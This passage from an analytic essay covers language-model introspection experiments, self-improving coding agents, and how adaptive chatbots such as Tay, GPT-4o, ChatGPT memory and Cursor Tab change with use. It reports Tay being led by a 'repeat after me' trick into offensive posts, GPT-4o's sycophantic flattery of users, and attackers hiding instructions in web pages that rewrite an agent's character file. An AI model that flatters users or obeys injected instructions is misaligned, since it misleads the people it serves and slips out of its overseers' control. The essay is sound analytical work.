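A model can correct itself without introspection, because it can check its written answer as it would check anyone else's. A model introspects only if its reports about its internal states come from access to those states. This is hard to establish because a good guess can be just as accurate. For example, a chatbot that says it is a language model is right, but it may be repeating what it learned in training.

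One approach compares a model with an observer that has the same outside information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better, it must have an advantage that does not come from those facts.

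Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, which is evidence against the explanation that it had memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. However, the models failed to predict behaviour that involved longer outputs.

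This is evidence that the model can report accurately on itself in simple tasks, but it may do so without anything like looking inward. It could work out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then report the second character, just as a man can predict what he would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu and choosing. Although this tells him something an observer doesn't know, it may teach him nothing about how he chooses.

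Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised another objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so GPT-4o may predict Llama badly for reasons unrelated to introspection. A fairer comparison would use a predictor almost identical to the model it was predicting.

They tested this with 21 openly available models and pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Each model assigns a probability to each sentence, so its preference for the first over the second is

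log P(first) − log P(second).

They also asked the models directly which sentence was better English. If a model can access its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model, such as one with the same training but different random starting weights.

Song and colleagues found no evidence that language models have special access to their own probabilities when answering questions about grammar or word prediction. A model's answers about grammar predicted another model's probabilities better the more similar the two models were, and they predicted its own probabilities no better than that similarity would explain. The models usually got the grammar right whether tested by their answers or by their probabilities, but the two methods agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is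 perfect agreement. So a model can know a good deal about grammar and answer questions about it accurately without reporting its own internal preferences.

The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior and Song and colleagues didn't. Training may give models some kind of introspective access, or the similarity between models may explain more of the earlier result than it seemed to.

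### Planting a concept inside the network

A more direct approach is to change a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. As a language model processes text, large sets of numbers called *activations* pass through a series of stages called *layers*. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a technique called *concept injection* on several of Anthropic's Claude models. To plant the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activations when prompts asked about other words. This gives a set of numbers v that represents bread. Adding a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer changes them to

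h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection.

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept. The order matters because a model that has started talking about bread for no reason could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

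Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The text was the same with or without an injection, so the models could not have used it to decide when to say yes. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not start answering yes to these questions, so the injection was not simply making it more agreeable.

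However, failures were much more common than successes. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model's output was a denial that it had detected anything, followed by a remark that the ocean remained calm. Even the successful replies contained details that nobody could check, such as how intense the thought felt. Lindsey regards these as possible embellishments.

Another experiment tested whether models use such access without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement about what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

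There was also some evidence that models can control their activations. When the prompt told a model to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, its activations came to resemble those for aquariums. The resemblance was weaker when the prompt told the model not to think about aquariums, but still stronger than usual.

In these experiments, models accurately reported their internal states on a minority of trials and had a little control over them. The experiments do not show a model evaluating its aims, since whether the concept "bread" has been added to its internal states has no bearing on what it ought to do.

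### What the models detect

Other groups soon repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected the injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

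Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual, but not reliably what it is, and then make up the rest. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour, as when shoppers praised the quality of identical stockings. The detection was also not very selective. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

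Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could detect a concept that had been injected into its processing earlier in a conversation. They injected the concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first part of the conversation, and removed it before asking the model about the injection. By default, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with the injection and 0.8% without it.

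The model's activations contained information about the injection even when it answered no. Translating the activations at each layer into words revealed a strong "yes" in the later middle layers that weakened just before the output. Under the best prompt, the activations also gave up to 1.66 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which of nine concepts had been injected. This fits poorly with the idea that models can't detect the content at all, but choosing from a list of nine is easier than naming a concept unaided. The injection also shifted answers to some questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may have been uncertainty.

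Training strongly affects these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that a version of Google's Gemma model trained only to predict text claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Training on pairs of better and worse answers enabled models to tell the difference. But training models to refuse some requests seems to suppress the reports. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity associated with refusal, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%.

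The same work traced part of the mechanism. Some features of the network promote "no" as the default answer. Many other features each respond to some kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the first group. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found that separate components play comparable roles in three families of models. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, and the models had to say which place or answer "none". Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, against 10% by chance. One small group of components influenced whether a model reported an injection, and another influenced which place it named. When Zou and colleagues redirected the second group's attention to a different place, the models most often named that place instead. These reports therefore depend on identifiable internal processes rather than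 lucky guesses.

### An alarm or an inner observer

An anomaly detector could produce all of these results. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that in Lindsey's design "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials in which they left the activations unaltered but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that can recognise tampering with its activations should not report tampering on these trials.

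When Singh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B the separate option of saying that the prompt had been manipulated, neither model could reliably distinguish this from the other kind of interference. In related experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, and did so fairly well. But simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better, so the models could have predicted the labels without monitoring their activations.

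For Singh and colleagues, a model introspects only if it represents its own state as a state. They note that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. A car's oil-pressure light works in much the same way. It accurately indicates an internal condition through direct access to it, but we would not say that the car is reflecting.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspective access, provided the report depends on the change in the right way. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. If it means reporting through access, then a report qualifies when it depends on an internal state and nobody could have inferred it from the text. Such a report does not show that the model has a general ability to examine itself.

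Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give another reason to distinguish these claims. They altered a 32-billion-parameter model's internal representation of one of nine sentences, then trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the model's later activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, so it had learned to report information that was already available to it early in training. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights.

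An injection at strength 4 in the first layer evidently leaves a conspicuous trace, so reporting it may be fairly easy. Success is weak evidence that a model can explain how it reached a diagnosis or why it recommended one school over another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed, which is fair if it means that access exists for some states and hasn't been shown for many others. To reflect on its aims, a model would need access to whatever drives its choices, and those states are harder to plant and check than the concept of bread.

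### An agent that rewrites its own code

A system can change itself without any such access. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Useful proofs are very hard to find. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with a test.

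It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program around it. The program lets the model run commands and edit files, and decides what text the model receives. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a set of programming problems, and automatic tests score its solutions.
2. A diagnosis step examines the record of those attempts and proposes, in ordinary language, a change to the agent. For example, it might propose a better tool for editing long files.
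3. The agent makes the change to its own code.
4. The new agent attempts the problems and receives a score.
5. The system stores new agents in an archive, from which later cycles can choose a starting point.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes the first three steps similarly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the archive forms a family tree whose branches let the search follow several lines at once. A change that looks unpromising at first can therefore lead to a better agent later.

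*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on a selection of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The language model's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from changes to the program around it.

This system monitors its performance, represents its own procedures and revises them. It reads its code and the record of its work as it would read another program's, so it does not need introspection. A human engineer with the same files could make the same diagnosis. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes report a planted concept but could not change its own network in response.

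Zhang and colleagues expected a better coder to be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. But an agent can do well on the test problems and still be a poor starting point for further changes. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. By this measure, an agent that scores 40% but whose descendants score 50% would be a better starting point than one that scores 45% but whose descendants score 42%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems.

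According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes another successor, earlier systems usually based each change on a single failed attempt at a single task. The new system also compares an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. This helps because one failure may have many causes. If another agent solves the same problem after running the tests first, that difference may explain why the first agent failed.

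SICA, a 2025 system, edits all of its own code and has no separate program for making improvements, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes. Its reported score rose from 17% to 53% on another selection of SWE-bench problems. Like the gains of the Gödel-style systems, this rise shows that a system can improve its own procedures when it has a clear measure of success. The results don't show which method is best, because they come from different problems and language models.

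### A model that writes its own training text

SEAL, a method from 2025, changes the model's weights. Suppose the model reads that the Severn Tunnel took thirteen years to build and opened in 1886. SEAL prompts it to list implications of the passage, such as that work began in about 1873. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) reproduces the prompt. SEAL then trains the model on these implications and the original passage, so that the information passes from its context into its weights.

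SEAL also teaches the model to write more useful training text. For each passage, the model writes several versions. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each version and asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The model then trains on the versions that led to better answers, so that it learns to write more text like them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, who introduced SEAL, reported that the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly with this method, compared with 33.5% when it trained only on the passages.

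In ordinary training, people choose the text, so SEAL gives the model some control over what it becomes. But this control is narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that the model supplies only training data and training settings, which a fixed procedure uses to produce new weights. The paper then describes a search over strategies for producing the data, under the same kind of restriction.

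SEAL demonstrates revision, but it does not require the model to know anything about itself. A teacher can find out which of her handouts work best by comparing exam results, without understanding how her pupils think. SEAL compares versions in the same way, with the model as the teacher and a copy of it as the pupil.

### Who sets the test

Each of these systems needs a standard for deciding which changes to keep, and in every case people supply it. The programmers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench determine what counts as a successful repair. The questions about the passage determine what counts as useful training text for SEAL. In Reflexion, the task environment determines whether an attempt has failed. *Recursivism* (2026) observes that the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its methods of solving problems and some of its methods of improving itself, but its overall objective stays fixed.

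Suppose the agent concluded in its diagnosis step that the benchmark rewards quick repairs that make software harder to maintain. It could write this down, and might rewrite itself to produce more careful repairs. But if the careful version scored lower, the search would favour other versions. The agent's criticism would not affect the test, just as the delivery robot's verdict changed nothing if the technician never read it.

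This arrangement is justified because a system that could rewrite its own test could get a perfect score by making the test trivial. A later system, AIDE², keeps a change it makes to itself only after an evaluation that is hidden from it, which makes it harder for the system to produce changes that merely suit the test. This safeguard makes the measured improvement more trustworthy by giving the system less control over what counts as improvement.

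Some agents can edit something closer to an aim. Lewis describes OpenClaw, a program that runs agents on any language model. OpenClaw stores an agent's character, outward identity and memory in separate text files, which the agent reads whenever it becomes active and can often rewrite. An agent whose file described it as eager to please could replace this with a commitment to blunt advice, and the change would affect its later behaviour without anyone scoring the change first.

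An agent's edit to its own character file could be a genuine revision of an aim. It could also result from a passing remark by the user or, as Lewis points out, from an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page the agent read. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could give copies of the agent the same instruction with either good or bad reasons for following it, and see whether the reasons affect what it writes.

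## How much autonomy adaptive chatbots have

An agent that rewrites its own character file will behave differently the next time it starts, no matter who suggested the change. Ordinary chatbots also retain traces of what people have told them. How much autonomy this gives a chatbot depends on where those traces are stored, how long they last and who decided what effect they would have.

### Three ways a conversation can leave a trace

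Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is allergic to peanuts and then asks for a recipe. The chatbot leaves peanuts out because the remark stays in its context for the rest of the conversation. The remark doesn't affect other users' recipes or carry over to his next conversation. In training, the network learned a general tendency to fit its replies to whatever came earlier in the text, so no engineer had to write a rule about allergies. The developer chose this update rule only indirectly, through the training text and the rewards.

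If the chatbot has a memory, the surrounding software may also save the allergy in its *stored notes* and add it to the context when he asks for another recipe a month later. The note lasts until he deletes it or the software revises it, and it normally affects only him. The company decides when the software writes notes and how later conversations use them, while a language model generates the words.

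He may also give the recipe a thumbs-up. The company can combine his rating with those of many other users and train on them, which produces *new weights*. His rating will have a tiny effect, but it will reach everyone who uses the new version and last as long as the company keeps that version or builds on it. The company chooses which ratings count and how much.

A user who has only the replies to go on sees the chatbot learn his diet, while an engineer who can inspect the weights sees a fixed network processing a note, much as we would expect from Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. The weights are the most durable of the three records and the least specific to the user. A chatbot's behavior can therefore depend heavily on experience without depending much on its experience with the person it is talking to.

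### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like an American aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and two messaging services. Its stated purpose was to research how people converse. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay could keep a simple profile of users who shared details such as a nickname or favourite food. Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets. Some of them praised Hitler, and one called the Moon landings a hoax. Microsoft shut Tay down in less than 24 hours.

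Microsoft never published enough about how Tay worked to establish whether the chatbot learned bigotry from its users, as people usually say. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that the company had not said which AI techniques it used, only that it had mined public data and employed a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay built on XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China. Neff and Nagy describe both as storing examples of conversations and searching them to rank possible replies. If Tay added users' messages to that store, its replies could have changed within hours without any change to a neural network's weights.

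On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, tried to reconstruct the chatbot Tay's day from public posts. Members of the message board 4chan had been provoking Tay since late morning, with little effect. Shortly before five o'clock, someone discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and instructions were on the board within minutes. Thomas first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated text and reused it in other conversations, but he withdrew the claim because he could find no example. He also found an offensive reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais that no "repeat after me" command had prompted, and thought it looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that recombines text from a large collection.

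Tay may have echoed people on command, which involves no learning, recombined text it had before its release, or stored what some users typed and repeated it to others. Thomas had no access to the code and could not rule any of these out. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond assumed the last, but doubted that "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" counted as learning. His doubt is reasonable if learning has to make behaviour fit its surroundings better, because a system can store a sentence without finding out when to use it.

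### The developer's duty of care

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had argued in 2008 that designers stay responsible for machines that modify themselves, and they thought Tay proved their point. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), they define *learning software* as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue that developers who let such software interact with the public take on a greater burden of care than usual.

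Miller and colleagues point out that conventional software stops changing when the company releases it, and that somebody on the team understands the code well enough to trace an error to its cause and repair it. Learning software keeps changing after release, often inside a neural network that nobody fully understands, so its developers cannot be confident about what it will do and may be unable to correct it quickly. But they do know that it might behave unexpectedly. Microsoft said it had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested it, and that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Miller and colleagues reply that all learning software has this kind of weakness, so not knowing how a program will behave is no excuse for releasing it.

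They draw four demands from this:

- Developers should control the setting in which the software first learns.
- The law should protect the public, with something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects.
- Developers should be open about what they don't know.
- Learning software should get more testing, more filtering and a longer wait before release than other software.

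They also think people should have checked Tay's tweets before the public saw them, at least on the first day. Its attackers would then not have known whether they had succeeded.

If Tay's worst tweets came from a leftover "repeat after me" rule, it is a poor example of the danger they describe, because a fixed program with the same rule would have said the same things. Their argument also does not separate the unpredictability of software that changes after release from that of a network nobody understands. A network with fixed weights has only the second problem, and it can still surprise its makers. This suggests a heavy duty of care for opaque software in general. Learning in public adds another reason for care, because it gives strangers some control over what the software says to other people.

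### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users changed ChatGPT's behaviour without attacking it. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This excessive agreeableness is called *sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

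OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback contributed to the model's sycophancy. Several reward signals are used to score the model's replies in training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

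A simple example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings have 0.2, the totals are

frank: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

If the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, the frank reply scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.78. Training now favours the flattering one, even though the replies and people's opinions of them are the same as before.

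OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update included several changes, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Stored notes may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

GPT-4o could not change its weights while people were talking to it. OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals and tested the result. A trial with a small number of users went well, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and nobody had tested it for sycophancy. Staff sided with the users and released the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it relied too much on short-term feedback, and puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Human control of updates makes it hard for a few users to corrupt a model within hours, as many people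 believe happened with Tay, but it did not stop a sycophantic update from reaching far more people at once.

The update made the model fit its environment better by one measure, since users tended to like its replies. It also made those replies depend more on what users wanted to hear. OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, and the model could presumably have explained why flattery is bad, but that principle did not control its replies.

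### Systems that keep adapting

ChatGPT keeps revising a summary of its past conversations with each user, which serves as its memory. Two people who ask it to plan a weekend may get different plans because one has mentioned a bad knee and the other a new baby.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that chatbots learn from their users, but point out that people still prescribe what they should learn and how. They also expect an agent to form new goals from its history. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack nuts with a stone may start trying to crack other things. A note about a bad knee changes how ChatGPT plans a good weekend, but does not obviously give it a new goal.

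Cursor Tab's weights change much more often. The model suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor, so it is not a chatbot, but it is an example of frequent learning from use. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Cursor said it released new versions to users several times a day and trained on which suggestions they accepted or rejected. Each round of release and data collection took an hour and a half to two hours.

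The company's example of a reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Making the suggestion increases the expected reward only if p is above 25%. The model can learn which suggestions those are without being told, and it can learn to make none when a programmer's intentions are unclear. But the company sets the 25% threshold by choosing the rewards. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the model would learn to make a suggestion only when p was above 50%.

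Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so the model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that people didn't want. This is useful learning from experience, and much faster than GPT-4o's training, but the value assigned to each experience still depends on the reward.

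### Placing the systems on Boden's dimensions

The table shows where the four systems fall on Boden's three dimensions. These placements are rough judgements, and the last column shows how much confidence the evidence supports. "Tab" means Cursor Tab.

| System | Dimension | Placement | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | History-dependence | Low to moderate | It kept user profiles and may have reused messages, but many of its worst tweets only echoed a command | Low |
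| Tay | Self-generation | Low | Staff supplied material and filters, though some of its combinations of phrases were probably unplanned | Low |
| Tay | Reflection and modification | None apparent | It repeated abuse on request, and Microsoft had to stop it | Moderate |
| Updated GPT-4o | History-dependence | High for the pooled past of its users, low for any one user without memory | OpenAI trained it on users' ratings, among other signals | High that ratings went in, moderate on their effect |
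| Updated GPT-4o | Self-generation | Intermediate for behaviour, very low for standards | Nobody asked for the flattery, but staff chose and weighted the rewards | Moderate |
| Updated GPT-4o | Reflection and modification | None apparent in the update | Users and staff noticed the fault, and staff corrected it | High for the update, low for single conversations |
| ChatGPT with memory | History-dependence | Moderate to high for each user | A lasting summary of past chats feeds into later ones | High that it persists, moderate on its influence |
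| ChatGPT with memory | Self-generation | Low to intermediate | A model writes the notes, but the company designed the process and its purpose | Moderate |
| ChatGPT with memory | Reflection and modification | Low | It revises notes about the user, which is not the same as revising its aims | Low |
| Tab | History-dependence | High across versions, low within one | Acceptances and rejections change the weights, but each version is fixed | High |
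| Tab | Self-generation | Intermediate for behaviour, very low for standards | It learned when to keep quiet under a reward that the company set | High |
| Tab | Reflection and modification | None apparent | A formula evaluates the suggestions, and a training program changes the weights | Moderate |

Several placements would change if we drew the system's boundary elsewhere. If we count OpenAI's staff as part of the system that produced the sycophantic update, then that system noticed a fault in its own standards, gave reasons against them and changed them. That is reflection of a high order, but it was done by the people in the system. The same is true of Tab if we include the engineers who choose its rewards.

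GPT-4o and Tab do well on history-dependence because training carries experience from one version to the next, though a single copy of either does not remember the users who shaped it. ChatGPT's memory influences the network less but comes closer to Boden's frightened dog, because the past of one continuing relationship affects what happens in it. None of the four systems clearly sets its own standards.

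### Tests that would improve the evidence

Experiments could firm up many of these entries. To find out *whether different histories produce different behaviour*, an experimenter could give two copies of a chatbot the same notes and instructions, then let one spend a month with a user who rewards blunt advice and the other with a user who prefers gentle advice. Both copies then get the same question about whether to resign from a job. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, one answer from each would prove little. Suppose that the experimenter restores the same starting point before each attempt and collects 100 answers from each copy, and that 70 are blunt from one and 40 from the other. The difference is 0.30, with a standard error of

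√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.07.

A difference more than four times its standard error is very unlikely to be luck, so the copies' histories must have affected their answers. The experimenter could express the effect in bits, as the information-theoretic scores do. But a program with the single rule "match the user's tone" would also pass, so the test measures dependence on history and provides little evidence about who generated the mechanism.

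A *reset* can show where the influence is stored. The experimenter starts a new conversation, then deletes the notes, then restores an earlier set of weights, and repeats the question after each step. If the bluntness disappears after the notes are deleted, it was stored in the notes. OpenAI did a crude version of the last step when it returned to the earlier GPT-4o. A similar test might have settled the argument about Tay. A tester could have used "repeat after me" to give Tay an invented word from one account, then looked for that word in its replies to others. Finding it would have shown that Tay stored and reused text. Not finding it would have been weaker evidence, since Tay might have stored the word but had no occasion to use it.

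Persistence alone does not show that a habit belongs to the system in any deeper sense. A computer virus also persists until somebody removes it, and so does an instruction that an attacker has slipped into a chatbot's notes.

*Resistance to arbitrary pressure* needs two conditions, because a chatbot that never changes its mind is no better governed than one that always gives in. The experimenter asks questions that have a defensible answer, then challenges each answer, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes with bare insistence. A useful score is

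D = P(changes answer | good reason) − P(changes answer | insistence).

A chatbot that changes its answer 90% of the time when given a good reason and 85% of the time when the user just insists scores 0.05. One that changes its answer 5% of the time in both conditions scores 0, and one that changes it 70% of the time for a good reason and 10% under insistence scores 0.60. Hammond's complaint that Tay could not tell when people were playing with it implies that Tay would score low.

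A high score would show that the chatbot responds to reasons, which many theories of self-governance require, but not that it judges those reasons by its own standard, since a company could reward it for this pattern. Testing only one topic could also mislead. Tay gave a fixed answer about Gamergate, a campaign of online harassment in video gaming, and pressure would not have changed it. Thomas thought somebody had written a rule to deter trolls.

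The hardest test is whether self-criticism changes later conduct. Suppose a chatbot reviews a week of its advice and concludes that it agreed with the user too readily. The experimenter makes three copies of the chatbot. The first keeps the criticism in its notes, the second has it deleted, and the third has it replaced with an assessment that the advice was about right. Each copy then advises a new user who has a bad plan. If only the first copy becomes more critical, the content of the evaluation caused the change.

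This would be better evidence than an eloquent apology. It would not show whether the criticism was accurate, however, and experiments on introspection do not establish that a model's account of itself generally comes from access to the relevant internal states. The experimenter should also give another copy of the chatbot the same words, presented as a stranger's comment. If the comment has the same effect, the chatbot may be following whatever is in its notes. To count as reflection, its response should depend on whether the criticism is justified, so the experimenter would have to plant some unjustified criticisms and see whether the chatbot rejects them.

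A chatbot could pass all of these tests and still have acquired its final standards entirely from training. The tests cover what a system can do now, so anyone who thinks autonomy depends on where a system's values came from will also want to know its history.

### What product scales measure

Companies and researchers increasingly grade AI products by autonomy, mostly for agents that carry out tasks with tools. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published in 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang defined five levels by the role left to the user:

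1. As an *operator*, the user makes the plans and decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a *consultant*, the user supplies expertise or preferences when the agent, which now takes the lead, asks for them.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it needs permission or cannot continue.
5. As an *observer*, the user can watch and can switch the agent off, but takes no part in the work.

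They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A company could move an AI travel agent from level 4 to level 5 by removing the screen on which the user confirms a booking, without changing how the agent evaluates a holiday.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what users let agents do. Anthropic timed how long Claude worked in Claude Code, its programming agent, before finishing, stopping to ask something or being interrupted by the user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared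 with 5%, apparently because they had switched from approving steps to watching for problems.

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes sooner and so appears less autonomous. A user can also raise the measured autonomy of an unchanged model by turning off approval requests.

The same study had Claude rate nearly a million individual actions by agents on a scale from 1, for following explicit instructions, to 10, for operating independently. The scale measures how closely people direct an action, regardless of who chose its purpose. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. Retrieving patients' records for someone who had asked for them averaged 3.2. These scores are rough, because a Claude model was judging agents that ran on Claude models, and some of the trades may have been simulated.

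METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something different again. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's original method fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

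Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but hardly changed the rate at which they double.

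The horizon measures a model's capability, while Anthropic's timings measure the operational independence that users allow. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish its work in one hour, and users might not let it work unattended for twelve. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at a time when only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

An agent that runs on Opus 4.6 and sends meeting reminders belongs on the top level of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale because its user is an observer. It scores 7.6 out of 10 for independence, and its model can complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours. But someone else decided that people should get reminders, and if the agent were instructed to send each one an hour late, it might do so just as reliably. It has a great deal of operational independence and capability,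 but its scores are not evidence of self-governance.

A system can rate as less autonomous on the scales because it shows a sign of self-monitoring. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude Code has some awareness of its own uncertainty, though it may also stop at the wrong moments. Each question ends a turn and involves the user, so an agent that asks because it recognises the limits of its knowledge would look less autonomous than one that guesses.

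METR's method has a similar limitation, because somebody must decide in advance what counts as completing a task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also included work that calls for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People still set these tasks and judged the results, so a model might do very well on all of them without ever questioning whether a task was worth doing.

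### Agency in conversation

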